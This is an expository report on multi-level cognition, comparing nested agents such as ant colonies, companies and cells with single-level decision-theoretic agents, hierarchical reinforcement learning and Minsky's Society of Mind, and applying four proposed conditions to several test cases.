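# Multi-level cognition: thinking at several scales, compared with single agents and scaffolded language models

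## What "level", "agent" and "cognition" mean

Multi-level cognition is the idea that a system can do something like thinking at several scales at once, with both the parts and the whole pursuing goals and solving problems of their own. Biologists have applied the idea to bodies and their cells, philosophers have applied it to organizations and their members, and it now comes up for AI systems in which several language models share a task. The phrase appears to have no fixed definition in the literature, and much of the disagreement around it arises because different fields use the words "level", "agent" and "cognition" differently.

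Some rock ants live in small colonies in cracks in stone. When something destroys the nest, scouts look for another. A scout that finds a good cavity goes back and leads a nestmate to it. Scouts hesitate longer before leading nestmates to a poor cavity, so ants build up faster at the better one. Once enough ants are inside, the scouts switch from leading nestmates to carrying them, and the colony moves in. Many of the ants have seen only one of the cavities, yet the colony usually ends up in the better one.

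When an ant colony moves into one of several cavities, there are at least three answers to what made the choice. One is that the colony compared the cavities and picked one. Another is that nothing compared them, because each ant followed a rule about when to recruit other ants, and "the colony chose" is shorthand for the result. The multi-level answer is that each ant chose whether to recruit and the colony chose where to live. Facts about ants settle part of this disagreement, and the rest depends on what words like "choose" and "agent" mean.

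### Four senses of "level"

In biology, a level is usually a rank in an order of parts and wholes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) gives a typical series that runs from atoms and molecules through cells, tissues, organs and organisms to groups and the biosphere, with the things at each level made of things from the level below. An ant, for example, is one level below its colony. In this report, "level" without a qualifier means this kind of rank, a *level of composition*. Even simple things have several. An old mechanical thermostat has at least three (the device, its metal strip and switch, and the atoms of the metal) but only one control process, in which the strip bends until it opens or closes a circuit.

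Cognitive scientists often use "level" in a different sense, which comes from the vision researcher David Marr. Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, asked what one would have to know to understand a supermarket cash register. The first thing is what it computes and why. It adds, because shoppers expect a bill to follow certain rules: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr took these rules to define addition. Strictly, they don't, because multiplication of positive numbers also obeys them, with 1 in place of zero, but his style of argument still works. The second thing is how the register adds, which means a way of writing numbers and a procedure, such as Arabic numerals and carrying digits from right to left. The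 third is what carries out the procedure, which is wires and transistors in the register and something very different in a child who does the same sum on paper. Marr called these levels of description computational theory, representation and algorithm, and hardware implementation.

All three levels describe the same object. The register is the same size whether it is described as an adder or as circuitry, so a thing can have three levels of description at a single level of composition. Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, because many algorithms can carry out the same computation and many kinds of machinery can run the same algorithm. He mentions a tic-tac-toe player that two programmers built out of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set. The number of levels also varies. Six years earlier, Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had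 counted four, with a separate level for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms, and LibreTexts' *Levelling the Field* adds one for the system's architecture. For language models, Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, concludes that where to draw the lines tends to be a choice that needs justifying.

Programmers use "level" for layers of abstraction. In the standard version of Python, a compiler translates the source text into bytecode, a more compact set of instructions. An interpreter written in C carries out the bytecode, the operating system decides when the interpreter runs, and the processor executes machine instructions. Each layer hides the details of the one beneath, so people can write Python without knowing any of this. Unlike a level of description, each layer is a working machine, and one can ask all of Marr's questions about it. Yet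 the whole stack can run on a single processor, and no layer needs a goal that differs from the program's, so the number of layers is not evidence of several agents.

Levels can also be levels of control, where a higher level limits what the processes below it can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits hierarchy theorists, including Herbert Simon and Howard Pattee, with separating these from levels of composition. Higher levels of control also tend to run more slowly. One driver works on three timescales, picking a route over minutes, changing lanes over seconds and correcting the steering several times a second, and each decision limits the faster ones. A housefly has levels of composition, such as cells and organs, but Marr describes its visual flight control as about five independent, inflexible systems, all very fast. A change in what the fly sees alters the torque of its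 flight within 21 milliseconds. On that description, the fly has no slower controller in charge of these systems.

### Doubts about tidy levels

Even composition may not sort nature into levels. A blue whale and a yeast cell are both organisms, so they should be at the same level, but the whale's parts include organs and tissues, while the yeast cell's include a membrane, a nucleus and mitochondria. The whale's gut bacteria are also organisms, even though they are parts of the whale.

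In *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels*, the philosopher Angela Potochnik uses cases like these to pose a dilemma about how to define levels. If every part of a whole belongs one level below it, then an elephant and a particle of waste share a level, because both are parts of one ecosystem, and a sodium ion can change level when it becomes part of something else. If wholes at one level must instead have parts of the same kind, then organs aren't a level between cells and organisms, because plenty of multicellular organisms have no organs. Size and speed can't replace composition as the basis for levels, because they don't always match it or each other. For example, the solder in one joint of an old water pipe creeps very slowly, but the resulting collapse of the whole network is sudden.

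Others keep the notion of levels but look for a better way to define them. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the notebook entry *Biological Order, or Levels of Organization* (1998), grants that the usual picture is probably about right but finds it too pat, since it is unclear where bones or the endocrine system belong. He would define units by causal ties instead of spatial containment. On his definition, items form a unit if they act on one another more strongly than on the outside world, and if removing any of them or adding another would spoil this. The philosopher William Wimsatt had already proposed a similar idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he takes levels to be the scales at which regularities cluster, so they would appear as peaks on a graph of predictability against size. Wimsatt also thought that the psychological and social realms are mostly "thickets"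 in which such order breaks down, which is a difficulty for multi-level cognition because people most want to speak of minds within minds in those realms.

The sceptics' arguments count most against the idea that levels are strata running across all of nature, which would let one ask whether a firm is on the same level as a coral reef. Multi-level cognition requires only that a particular system has parts, as an ant colony has ants. Philosophers who study mechanisms have reached a similar view. Carl Craver, for example, holds that a mechanism can be at a higher level than its own components whether or not the components of different mechanisms belong to a common level. There is still a doubt about boundaries. If strength of interaction determines what counts as a whole, and strength comes in degrees, then there may be no exact number of wholes in a given collection of parts.

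### The single-level agent

Decision theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, mostly leave all this aside. In decision theory an agent has a set of possible acts, a probability P(s) for each state s that the world might be in, and a utility function U, which gives a number to each outcome according to how much the agent values it. The rational act is the one with the highest expected utility:

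EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s), with the sum running over the states s.

Suppose the colony is such an agent, and that a nearby cavity is worth 6 for certain, while a farther one is worth 10 if it is dry and 0 if it is damp. If the probability that the far cavity is dry is 0.7, moving there has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the colony should go. If the probability is 0.5, the expected utility is only 5, so the colony should choose the near cavity.

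Reinforcement learning extends the scheme over time. At each step t, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a reward r(t). Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action based on what has happened so far. The best policy maximizes the expected value of r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) + …, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Either way, there is one boundary, with observations coming in and actions going out, one utility or reward function, and one policy or decision rule. An agent with several wishes still fits, because the function can weigh them and return a single number. Whatever lies inside the boundary counts only as mechanism. Here, *single-level agent* means anything modeled this way. The calculation about the damp cavity has no term for ants, and it would give the same result for a person or a computer program.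 There may be further agents inside the boundary, but the model has no variable for them. If half the scouts favored the near cavity, their disagreement would appear as noise or as an odd-looking utility function, if it appeared at all.

### Dennett's three stances

One can write down a utility function for almost anything, so we need a test for when doing so is apt. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, based his test on prediction. From the *physical stance*, one predicts what a thing will do from its material makeup and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, one ignores the material and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anybody can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has springs or silicon inside, but predicting what it will do when filled with liquid helium requires the physical stance.

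To take the *intentional stance* toward a system is to treat it as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose. One then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. As a rough rule, one assumes it believes every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available. The single-level agent is more or less a mathematical version of this stance, with probabilities for beliefs and utilities for desires. Dennett holds that a system really has beliefs if this method reliably predicts much of its behavior, and that having beliefs consists of nothing more than being predictable in this way.

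That seems to let in far too much. Dennett gives the example of a lectern, which behaves just as one would expect if it believed it stood at the center of the civilized world and wanted to stay there. He excludes the lectern because crediting it with beliefs doesn't improve our predictions, since everyone already knew it would stay put. Robert Nozick raised a subtler objection: Martians with a perfect knowledge of physics could predict human beings particle by particle, so beliefs and desires seem to be needed only by observers of limited ability. Dennett replies that these Martians would miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with any of indefinitely many finger movements and sounds, all with the same effect on the market, and only someone who recognizes them as orders can see what they have in common. On this view, we are free to choose a stance, but how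 well it predicts is an objective matter.

The test applies at any level of composition. An observer can take the intentional stance toward a scout, the colony, or both. As with the lectern, attributing beliefs to the colony adds nothing if a few rules about single ants already predict the move just as easily. Even when the attribution succeeds, it may be unclear what the beliefs are about. Dennett grants a thermostat perhaps half a dozen beliefs, but notes that the same control mechanism, with different attachments, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little about it ties its states to heat. As a system gains ways of sensing and acting, fewer interpretations fit it.

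### Minimal and demanding definitions of cognition

Researchers on animal behavior often use Sara Shettleworth's definition of cognition, quoted in *Unification of Mind and Matter through Hierarchical Extension of Cognition*, as the set of mechanisms by which animals acquire, process, store and act on information. Pamela Lyon's definition, which Robert Chis-Ciure and Levin adopt in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, extends to all organisms and adds a purpose. It defines cognition as the mechanisms through which an organism gets to know features of its surroundings, values them and deals with them productively, so as to survive, grow and reproduce. The definition is associated with research on "basal" cognition, and in *Reframing cognition*, Lyon, Keijzer and colleagues (2021) support that program's view that the study of minds should begin with simple living things. Lyon's definition applies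 to organisms with or without brains, but it excludes firms and computer programs, and it is unclear whether it covers ant colonies.

An older test is less tied to biology. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist William James compared iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly toward a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs it or finds a way around. He can keep changing his path to reach the same goal, while the filings' path is fixed. James took "the choice of means" for reaching future ends as the mark of mentality. Chis-Ciure and Levin use the same idea to define intelligence. They measure it by dividing the resources a random walk needs to reach the goal by those the agent needs, then taking the base-ten logarithm. A score of 2 means that the agent needs a hundredth of the resources a random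 walk would.

Here, *cognition* in the minimal sense means taking in information and using it to reach or keep a goal by varied means when conditions change. It doesn't require an organism. A mechanical thermostat doesn't qualify because it has a goal of sorts but only one means of reaching it. An ant colony is a better candidate because it can reach a good nest through many different scouts and routes.

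Some philosophers find this far too weak. Fred Adams argues that people who speak of cognition in cells or plants shift between different meanings of words like "learning" and "memory". According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, he holds that real cognition needs internal states that represent things, can be false, and represent things under particular aspects (one can believe that the glass holds water without believing that it holds H₂O). They reply that simple versions of all three features exist outside brains. For instance, flatworm tissue stores a pattern for how many heads to regrow, which can differ from the number the worm has now, and ant colonies fall for visual illusions.

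Those examples bear more on error than on aspect, and it's hard to find anything in them like the water and H₂O example. Even on error, the two sides can disagree about the same event. If a thermostat next to a hot lamp switches off the heating in a cold room, one side could say that it falsely believes the room is warm, and the other that it is just in a bad spot. Its behavior is the same either way, so a critic who holds to the demanding definition can accept every experiment on cells or colonies and still refuse to call them cognitive. Adams's demand for representations is an example of what *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* calls a definition-first approach, in which one sets a criterion and then sees what meets it. Chis-Ciure and Levin prefer to work from the bottom up and keep definitions flexible, so long as this leads to new discoveries. *Cognitive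 science meets the mark of the cognitive* argues against looking for a precise criterion, on the ground that cognitive science can get on without a prescribed domain. A working definition is probably enough if one keeps track of which claims depend on it.

In this report, cognition does not imply consciousness. A colony might solve the problem of where to live without having any experiences. People have not always kept cognition and consciousness apart. James reports that psychologists used his test when discussing how much consciousness the nerve centers of reptiles involve. Chis-Ciure and Levin make no claim about whether tissues are conscious, but they would take the possibility seriously to the extent that consciousness goes along with features measurable both inside and outside brains.

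## What makes cognition multi-level

A chess program changes its moves in response to its opponent's, so it arguably passes the minimal test for cognition, but no part of it pursues a smaller goal of its own. Researchers disagree about what more a system needs to count as multi-level.

### Three published accounts

The biologist Michael Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, starts from the claim that all thinking things are collectives, because they all have parts. What he calls a Self can pursue goals, has memories that combine separate experiences, and is the thing that rewards and punishments act on. All three must occur at a larger scale than any of its components could manage alone. When a rat learns to press a lever for food, cells in its paw touch the lever and cells in its gut absorb the sugar, but no cell does both, so only the rat can connect the two.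 Conlin, Gupta and Hammer (2010), in *Where to find the mind*, cite Edwin Hutchins's study of airplane cockpits, where the crew and instruments together keep track of the changing safe landing speed, which no single crew member or instrument does alone.

Levin decides how much agency to attribute to something by asking which model best helps people predict and control it. A trainer can teach a pigeon to tell videos of dance from videos of martial arts by rewarding right answers, without considering its neurons. Levin denies that a thermos knows anything, because ordinary thermodynamics already explains all it does. Dennett denies that a lectern has beliefs for much the same reason. Levin also thinks that Selves consist of smaller Selves, which cooperate and compete with their neighbors and with the larger Self.

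Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* sets a weaker requirement. Kulveit, who founded a research group in Prague on the alignment of complex systems, is interested in any system with at least two layers that are useful to think of as agents. He explains on the AI safety podcast AXRP, in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), that by an agent he means something that the intentional stance describes briefly and efficiently. For example, "The cat is chasing the mouse" is a short description, while a physical description of the same cat would be very long. Companies and their departments are two-layer systems of this kind, as are social movements and their members. His definition doesn't require the two layers to want different things.

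*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2024) uses physics to explain how minds can be nested inside larger minds. Its authors build on active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as two ways of keeping what a system senses close to what its model of the world predicts. They argue that a thing can keep its boundary in a changing world only if it can predict and control what happens there. This applies to the parts as well as the whole, so the same loop of perception and action recurs at every scale. For example, a school of fish can sense how light varies over a wide area although each fish detects only the light around it. However, interacting agents don't automatically form a larger agent. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) lists conditions under which one can describe several of them as a single higher-level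 agent, with the signals between them counted as internal to it.

A rowing crew shows where the three accounts differ. Suppose all eight rowers want to win, and winning is the crew's only goal. On Levin's account, the crew isn't a Self unless it has some goal or memory that no rower has. Kulveit would ask only whether describing the crew as wanting things helps predict the race. Friston and colleagues think collective intelligence rests on shared narratives and goals, so for them the common goal is a reason to treat the crew as a collective intelligence.

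### Four conditions

The working definition here takes something from each account. A system has multi-level cognition if it meets four conditions:

1. Its parts compose it, so that they are at one level and the whole is at a higher one.
2. The whole and at least some of the parts have cognition in the minimal sense.
3. The whole has a goal that no part holds.
4. Each level constrains the other.

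The first condition excludes chains of command. A manager is at the same level as the people who report to her, because she doesn't consist of them, and the department that includes them all is one level up. Herbert Simon, quoted at the head of the textbook chapter *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, defines a hierarchic system as one whose subsystems are hierarchic in turn, down to some lowest kind. He adds that it is somewhat arbitrary where one stops dividing, but this doesn't matter here because two levels are enough. None of the three accounts rejects this condition, but Levin would loosen it. He counts past and future versions of a Self among the things that compete and cooperate within it, and a woman's younger self isn't part of her in the way that her cells are.

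Without the second condition, almost anything would qualify. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, point out that one can model anything as maximizing a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, since whatever it does is then optimal. Such a model is compatible with any behavior, so it predicts nothing. They call an agent non-trivial only if it responds differently in at least two situations. The minimal test is stricter, because it also requires the different responses to serve a goal.

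Levin would reject any such threshold. He sees no line between true cognition and mere physics, and he calls simple circuits that keep something steady, such as a thermostat's, the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. He would rather ask how much cognition a thing has and of what kind. Friston and colleagues go further and apply their theory to everything "from rocks to rockstars". Kulveit would keep the condition but test it by whether the intentional stance is useful at both layers. If everything passes at every level, the condition can't separate a company from a pile of stones. A threshold makes that distinction possible, although there may well be no natural boundary and some verdicts close to the threshold will be arbitrary.

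The accounts differ most on the third condition, that the whole has at least one goal that none of its parts holds. Here, a part *holds* a goal if it would work toward that goal itself and change its methods when they failed. The whole may share all its other goals with its parts. This condition is close to Levin's own formula, but the other two accounts would reject it as a requirement. The argument for it is that the rowers' wish to win already explains everything that the crew's wish to win would explain.

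A whole can have a goal that none of its parts has. Jørgensen and colleagues analyze a simple example from reinforcement learning, the actor-critic algorithm. The *critic* predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the *actor* picks the action with the highest prediction. The critic's only goal is to predict accurately, and the actor's is to get a high prediction. Suppose that action A brings a reward of 2 and action B a reward of 4, but the critic initially predicts 5 for A and 3 for B. The actor picks A and receives 2, so the critic lowers its prediction for A to 2. B now has the higher prediction, so the actor picks B and receives 4. The pair has moved to the better action, although neither component has the goal of maximizing the actual reward. Jørgensen and colleagues show that a model with a single reward-maximizing agent is a valid abstraction of the two-part model, which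 justifies attributing that goal to the pair. This doesn't show that the pair has multi-level cognition. A simple critic corrects its errors by one fixed rule, so it fails the second condition for the same reason a thermostat does.

The fourth condition separates a whole that affects its parts from a summary of them. The average opinion in a country changes when people change their minds, but if nobody publishes or acts on the average, it has no effect on them. Here, a whole constrains a part if a change in the whole's organization or goals changes what the part can do or what it gains by doing it.

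Conlin and colleagues describe a group of students in which the group and its members influenced each other. Four students were filling in a physics worksheet about a collision between a truck and a car, with their eyes down and their voices flat. One student, Dianna, sat up and asked about something the instructor had said in class. The others glanced up one by one and went back to the worksheet, and nobody spoke for about ten seconds. Then Dianna said she hated the word "intuitively", which was in the question. All four looked up and began a lively discussion of what happens in a collision. The group's way of working had persisted after Dianna's first remark but changed after her second. Conlin and colleagues take the group to be the unit of cognition in this episode because the students' behaviors formed a cluster, persisted, resisted disturbance and then changed together. In another episode,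 they find evidence only for an individual as the unit. Their method helps find the right level, but it doesn't show whether the group had a goal of its own.

Levin would accept the fourth condition. He suggests that a whole might change the options open to its parts so that each part can follow its own incentives and still serve the larger goal. For example, if a company pays its salespeople a bonus for every returning customer, they need to care only about the bonus. Their competence in turn frees the directors from planning each sale. Kulveit's definition doesn't include the condition, though he wants a formal theory that could express such influences, including a corporation's wish for more loyal employees. Friston and colleagues derive the intelligence of a whole from the interaction of its parts, so their account needs at least the parts' influence on the whole.

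### Hierarchy within a single agent

Many engineered hierarchies fail these conditions. A planning program may divide a trip into buying a ticket, packing and getting to the station, but these subgoals exist only to serve the trip and disappear if the program cancels it. By contrast, if a company cancels a project, the engineers working on it still want their salaries, and some still want to finish it.

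Hierarchical reinforcement learning is easier to confuse with multi-level cognition. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone with a controller that acts every 0.03 seconds, so that a 30-second mission takes 1,000 decisions. A "flat" agent chooses afresh at every step. A hierarchical agent can choose an *option*, such as flying to a landmark, which then runs for many steps. In its standard form, an option consists of a set of states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. If every option takes three seconds, the drone makes only ten choices at the upper layer. When an option runs for k steps, its value to the agent is the expected value of

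r(0) + γr(1) + … + γᵏ⁻¹r(k−1) + γᵏV,

where V is the value of the state in which the option ends. The r's are the same rewards that a flat agent would add up, so there is still one reward function, and the upper and lower layers are levels of control instead of levels of composition.

Hierarchy mostly helps an agent learn faster. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) compares options to subroutines in a computer program, which programmers can reuse without thinking about how they work. An agent with options can explore in longer, more purposeful stretches, and can more easily trace a success to the decision that led to it. But a fixed set of options may exclude the best policy, which a flat agent can always represent. The paper mentions a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors, which saves it from learning the movements but may fail on a stuck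 door that needs a push and a jiggle.

Feudal reinforcement learning, an early version introduced by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton in 1993, comes closer to nested agents. Managers set tasks for workers and reward them for carrying out the tasks, even when a task turns out to be a bad idea, so the workers' goals differ from the system's. But the top manager is also a part of the system, and it pursues the reward for the whole task, so the third condition fails.

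A hierarchy isn't multi-level just because its layers influence each other, either. *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control* describes controllers in which each layer receives commands from the layer above and percepts, or processed observations, from the layer below. The layer combines these with what it remembers, then sends commands down and percepts up. A delivery robot might have one layer that chooses the next room and another that steers around chairs. These layers constantly constrain each other, but both serve the same goal of making the delivery.

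A mind can be modular without being multi-level. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* calls an agent modular if it consists of interacting modules that one can understand separately. A mind might have one module for recognizing faces and another for parsing sentences. A module can be very good at its job without being an agent. A module that doesn't pursue some end by varied means is a mechanism inside an agent, so the mind fails the second condition at the lower level. A mind could be both modular and multi-level if its modules did pursue ends by varied means.

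Psychologists also distinguish fast from slow thinking. Most people answer 2 + 2 at once and work out 17 × 24 step by step, but the fast process isn't part of the slow one, and the same person does both. Metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, adds a new subject of thought but not a second thinker. For example, a student who notices that she hasn't understood a page and rereads it is monitoring herself. The term "multi-level" can mislead, because it is also used for kinds of thinking within one mind. *Integrated Cognition* (Rolfe and Haugh, 2004) describes a "Multi-Level Mind" with six layers, from instinct through deliberation to self-consciousness. The scheme comes from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky.

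Distributed computing has parts and wholes, but it is one computation carried out in many places, because no computer needs a goal of its own. For example, a thousand computers can each search a different section of an archive, and someone then combines the results.

Ordinary multi-agent systems have the opposite defect, because the parts may be capable agents while the whole has no goal. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) warns that agents that are safe individually can still produce a deadlock. For example, two delivery robots that meet in a narrow corridor may each wait forever for the other to back up. The jam is a property of the system that neither robot was aiming for, but it isn't a goal of the system, because the system does nothing to restore the jam if someone moves one of the robots.

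### Minsky's Society of Mind

Minsky's theory in *The Society of Mind* (1986) is a harder case. He set out to explain intelligence without assuming that its parts are intelligent. In his theory, a mind consists of many "agents" made of simpler agents, and the simplest do things that require no thought. A child who stacks blocks has an agent called Builder, which depends on others that find a block, pick it up and put it on the tower. Builder by itself only turns other agents on and off, but together with all the agents below it, it can build a tower.

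Conlin and colleagues describe another of Minsky's agents, More, which compares two amounts and decides which is greater. It consists of agents for different ways of comparing. Minsky used it to explain an experiment by the psychologist Jean Piaget, in which young children say that there is more water after someone pours it from a wide glass into a tall, thin one. Older children know that the amount is the same. In Minsky's explanation, the older child's More has one agent that compares heights and another that compares widths. When these disagree, a different agent decides by considering whether anyone added or removed water.

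Whether this mind is multi-level depends on which two levels one compares. The second condition fails between the simplest agents and the agents they make up, as it must somewhere in any theory that explains minds by things that aren't minds. Friston and colleagues deny that the nesting goes on forever, arguing that the loop of perception and action takes simpler forms in simpler things. But their theory lacks the mindless bottom level that Minsky's needs.

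The theory does better with higher-level agents. More's task is to decide which amount is greater, and it can do this in different ways. The child wants the bigger drink, but More has no such goal. Thirst determines when More is used, and More's answer determines which glass the child takes. On that reading, More and the child meet all four conditions. A skeptic can reply that More is just a subroutine that tries one method after another, since everything it does is useful to the child. Builder is a better candidate for an agent because, in Minsky's account, it competes for control of the child with Wrecker, an agent whose goal is to knock the tower down.

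Under this definition, a Minskyan mind is therefore multi-level if it contains agents like Builder, even though its lowest agents are mechanisms. Evidence that the brain has specialized regions doesn't settle whether human minds contain such agents, because brain regions can have different abilities, and even different tendencies, without being agents.

### Seven test cases

The table applies the conditions to seven systems, with each system's parts in parentheses. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the kind of chip on which companies train most large AI models. Kulveit uses the tea society, a university club for people who like tea, as an example of a whole with a little agency.

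| System | 1. Parts compose the whole | 2. Cognition at both levels | 3. A goal no part holds | 4. Constraint both ways | Multi-level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical thermostat (strip and switch) | Yes | No, at neither level | Yes, a very simple one | Yes | No |
| Crowd in a mall (people) | Loosely | Parts only | No | Weakly | No |
| GPU cluster (chips) | Yes | At most the whole | No | Yes | No |
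| Tea society (members) | Yes | Yes, though the whole only just passes | Doubtful | Yes | Borderline |
| Company (employees) | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Usually |
| Ant colony (ants) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human being (cells) | Yes | Yes, if cells pass | Yes | Yes | Yes, if cells pass |

The thermostat meets every condition except the second. The strip bends with the temperature but has no tendency to keep it steady, so the goal belongs to the whole device. The strip switches the circuit, and the dial sets the temperature at which it does so. Even if we follow Levin and attribute a tiny amount of cognition to thermostats, the strip would also need some for the device to be multi-level.

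A GPU cluster can still finish a job when a chip fails, because the software that schedules the work can restart the job on another machine. This looks like reaching a goal by varied means, but the goal of finishing the job is in the scheduler, which is only one part of the cluster. The chips just carry out instructions. The cluster is therefore at most a single-level agent, however much hardware it has.

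A random crowd, by contrast, has capable parts but no goal as a whole. In *Hierarchical Agency*, a dialogue between Kulveit and the language model Claude, Claude contrasts such a crowd with an ant colony, and Kulveit replies, "You get it". If shoppers in a mall hear an alarm and start telling each other which exits are open, they may for a few minutes be more like Friston's fish than like strangers. *Cognition spaces* (2026) describes the group patterns of flocks and schools as transient because they depend on real-time coupling. A judgment about a crowd may therefore hold only for a particular moment.

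The tea society meets Kulveit's definition because we can predict much of what it does by assuming that it wants to keep holding tastings. If the secretary moves away, the members find another, and if the usual room is closed, they meet elsewhere. But the members probably want the tastings too, in which case the goal is also theirs and the society fails the third condition. It would meet that condition if it kept pursuing an aim that no current member cared about, such as spending a bequest on a journal.

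A company meets the third condition more easily because its departments want different things. Suppose the sales department wants low prices, the finance department wants high margins, and they settle on a price that neither would have chosen. If the company then adjusts its costs and advertising to defend that price, it has a goal that came from its departments but that neither of them held. A firm whose owner makes every decision may not meet the condition, since all its goals could be hers. Whether a firm meets it can also depend on how the firm is described. *a phylogeny of agents* presents a hypothetical, fully automated firm that one observer could describe as a market, another as a predictive system and a third as a utility maximizer. These descriptions may give the firm different goals, so it could meet the condition under one description and fail it under another.

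The ant colony is a clearer case. An ant can find its way around an obstacle, so the parts arguably have minimal cognition. A rock ant that has seen only one cavity can't be aiming for the better of two, but its colony usually moves to the better one. The colony's need for a nest changes what the ants do, and the ants' recruiting determines where the colony goes. One objection is that "the better cavity" is an outcome of the ants' rules and not a goal. The best reply is that the colony can reach it in various ways, whereas the jammed robots have no way to restore their jam.

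Whether a human being's cognition is multi-level depends on whether her cells pursue goals of their own by varied means. This is uncertain, though Levin and others have experimental evidence that they do. Cells don't share the person's goals, such as catching a train, and the influence clearly runs both ways. Someone who decides to fast makes her cells switch to other fuels, and cells fighting an infection can send her to bed. Kulveit also divides people into parts with different desires, such as a wish to reduce the risks from AI and a liking for good tea. It is less clear that these parts are agents, since one person can simply want two things.

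A system can also stop meeting these conditions. In the AXRP interview, Kulveit describes a cult as a larger agent that takes agency away from its members. The members approve of what they are doing and want what the cult wants, but some of them have come to seem slightly robotic. In the extreme case, such a cult would fail the third condition because its members hold all its goals, and perhaps the second because they no longer adapt their behavior to ends of their own. It would be close to a single-level agent with human components. The larger agent can also lose agency. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that levels can compete, become disconnected or pursue incompatible goals, as in cancer. Kulveit likewise says that when too much agency moves down to the parts, the larger agent becomes weak or falls apart. A company whose departments pursued only their own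 ends would fail the second condition at the upper level, even if it still existed in name.

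## Below the individual: cells and tissues

Much of the evidence that cells have their own goals comes from Michael Levin's laboratory at Tufts University. Levin uses it to argue that cognition exists well below the level of the individual animal.

### The argument from problem-solving

The argument has three steps:

1. Cognition, in its simplest form, is the ability to reach a goal by varied means when conditions change.
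2. Cells and tissues have this ability, although they mostly use it to manage their chemistry and build bodies.
3. Cells and tissues therefore have cognition, to a degree that depends on how large their goals are and how flexibly they reach them.

The first step is William James's test, which Romeo passes and the iron filings fail. Anyone who uses "cognition" in the minimal sense accepts the test as a definition, so for them the argument depends mainly on the second step.

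People readily notice intelligence in things that move through ordinary space, such as a rat in a maze. *Darwin's agential materials* (Levin, 2023) extends the idea of navigation to other "problem spaces", or sets of possible states. A cell's position in transcriptional space is the pattern of genes it is using. Its position in physiological space includes its voltage and chemical concentrations. A growing body's position in anatomical space is its shape, which changes through processes such as cell division, migration and death.

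Frogs provide an example of navigation in anatomical space. Experimenters can produce tadpoles whose eyes, jaws and other facial organs are in the wrong places. According to *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body*, these organs take unusual paths as the tadpole matures and stop when they have formed a normal frog face. If each organ moved a fixed distance in a fixed direction, the adult frog's organs would also be in the wrong places.

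Newts can also build the same structure in two ways. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* describes a kidney tubule that normally has eight to ten cells around its circumference. When experimenters give newts extra copies of their genome, the cells grow larger and fewer of them form the same tube. If the cells are enormous, a single cell bends around itself and leaves a channel in the middle, relying on its internal skeleton instead of the usual communication between cells.

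Recovery is the important part of these examples because complexity alone is weak evidence of a goal. Levin mentions the Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on or off depending on their neighbors. These simple rules can produce patterns called gliders, which move across the grid. If someone changes a few squares of a glider, the rules include no mechanism for restoring it, whereas an embryo can make up for a disturbance.

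The third step is that cognition comes in degrees. Levin draws no line between cognition and physics, partly because every person began as an egg cell and embryologists have found no moment at which chemistry became a mind. Engineers can also combine living cells with robots in any proportion, which would create borderline cases wherever someone drew the line.

These facts make a sharp line implausible, but they don't show that the earliest stages have a small amount of cognition. A child becomes tall gradually, but it doesn't follow that newborns are slightly tall. Levin answers that saying a system knows something differs from saying it "knows" it only in how useful the description is. He also says that his hypotheses about how electrical signals coordinate cells don't depend on finding minds everywhere. One can therefore accept the biology and reject the third step.

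### The multiscale competency architecture and the cognitive light cone

Levin calls the organization of living things a *multiscale competency architecture*. Molecular networks, cells, tissues and organs each solve problems in their own spaces and can adjust to disturbances without instructions for every detail. Chis-Ciure and Levin add that the parts may have no information about the larger goal they serve. A cell in a regrowing limb, for example, responds to signals from its neighbors and doesn't need a plan of the limb.

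Levin traces the abilities of animal cells to their ancestors, free-living single-celled organisms that had to find food and survive on their own. Evolution therefore works with material that already behaves in complicated ways, and it can change a large structure by changing the signals that cells respond to. Levin thinks this helps explain how evolution produces workable bodies so quickly.

The relation between genes and anatomy is correspondingly indirect. Suppose someone makes an embryo half from frog cells and half from the cells of an axolotl, a salamander that has legs as an embryo. Biologists have both genomes, but Levin says they can't predict whether the "frogolotl" would have legs. He considers this a question about collective decisions among cells. The example doesn't show that cells make decisions, since the weather is also hard to predict and we don't attribute decisions to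 the air. The scrambled tadpoles are better evidence of collective decisions because they recover.

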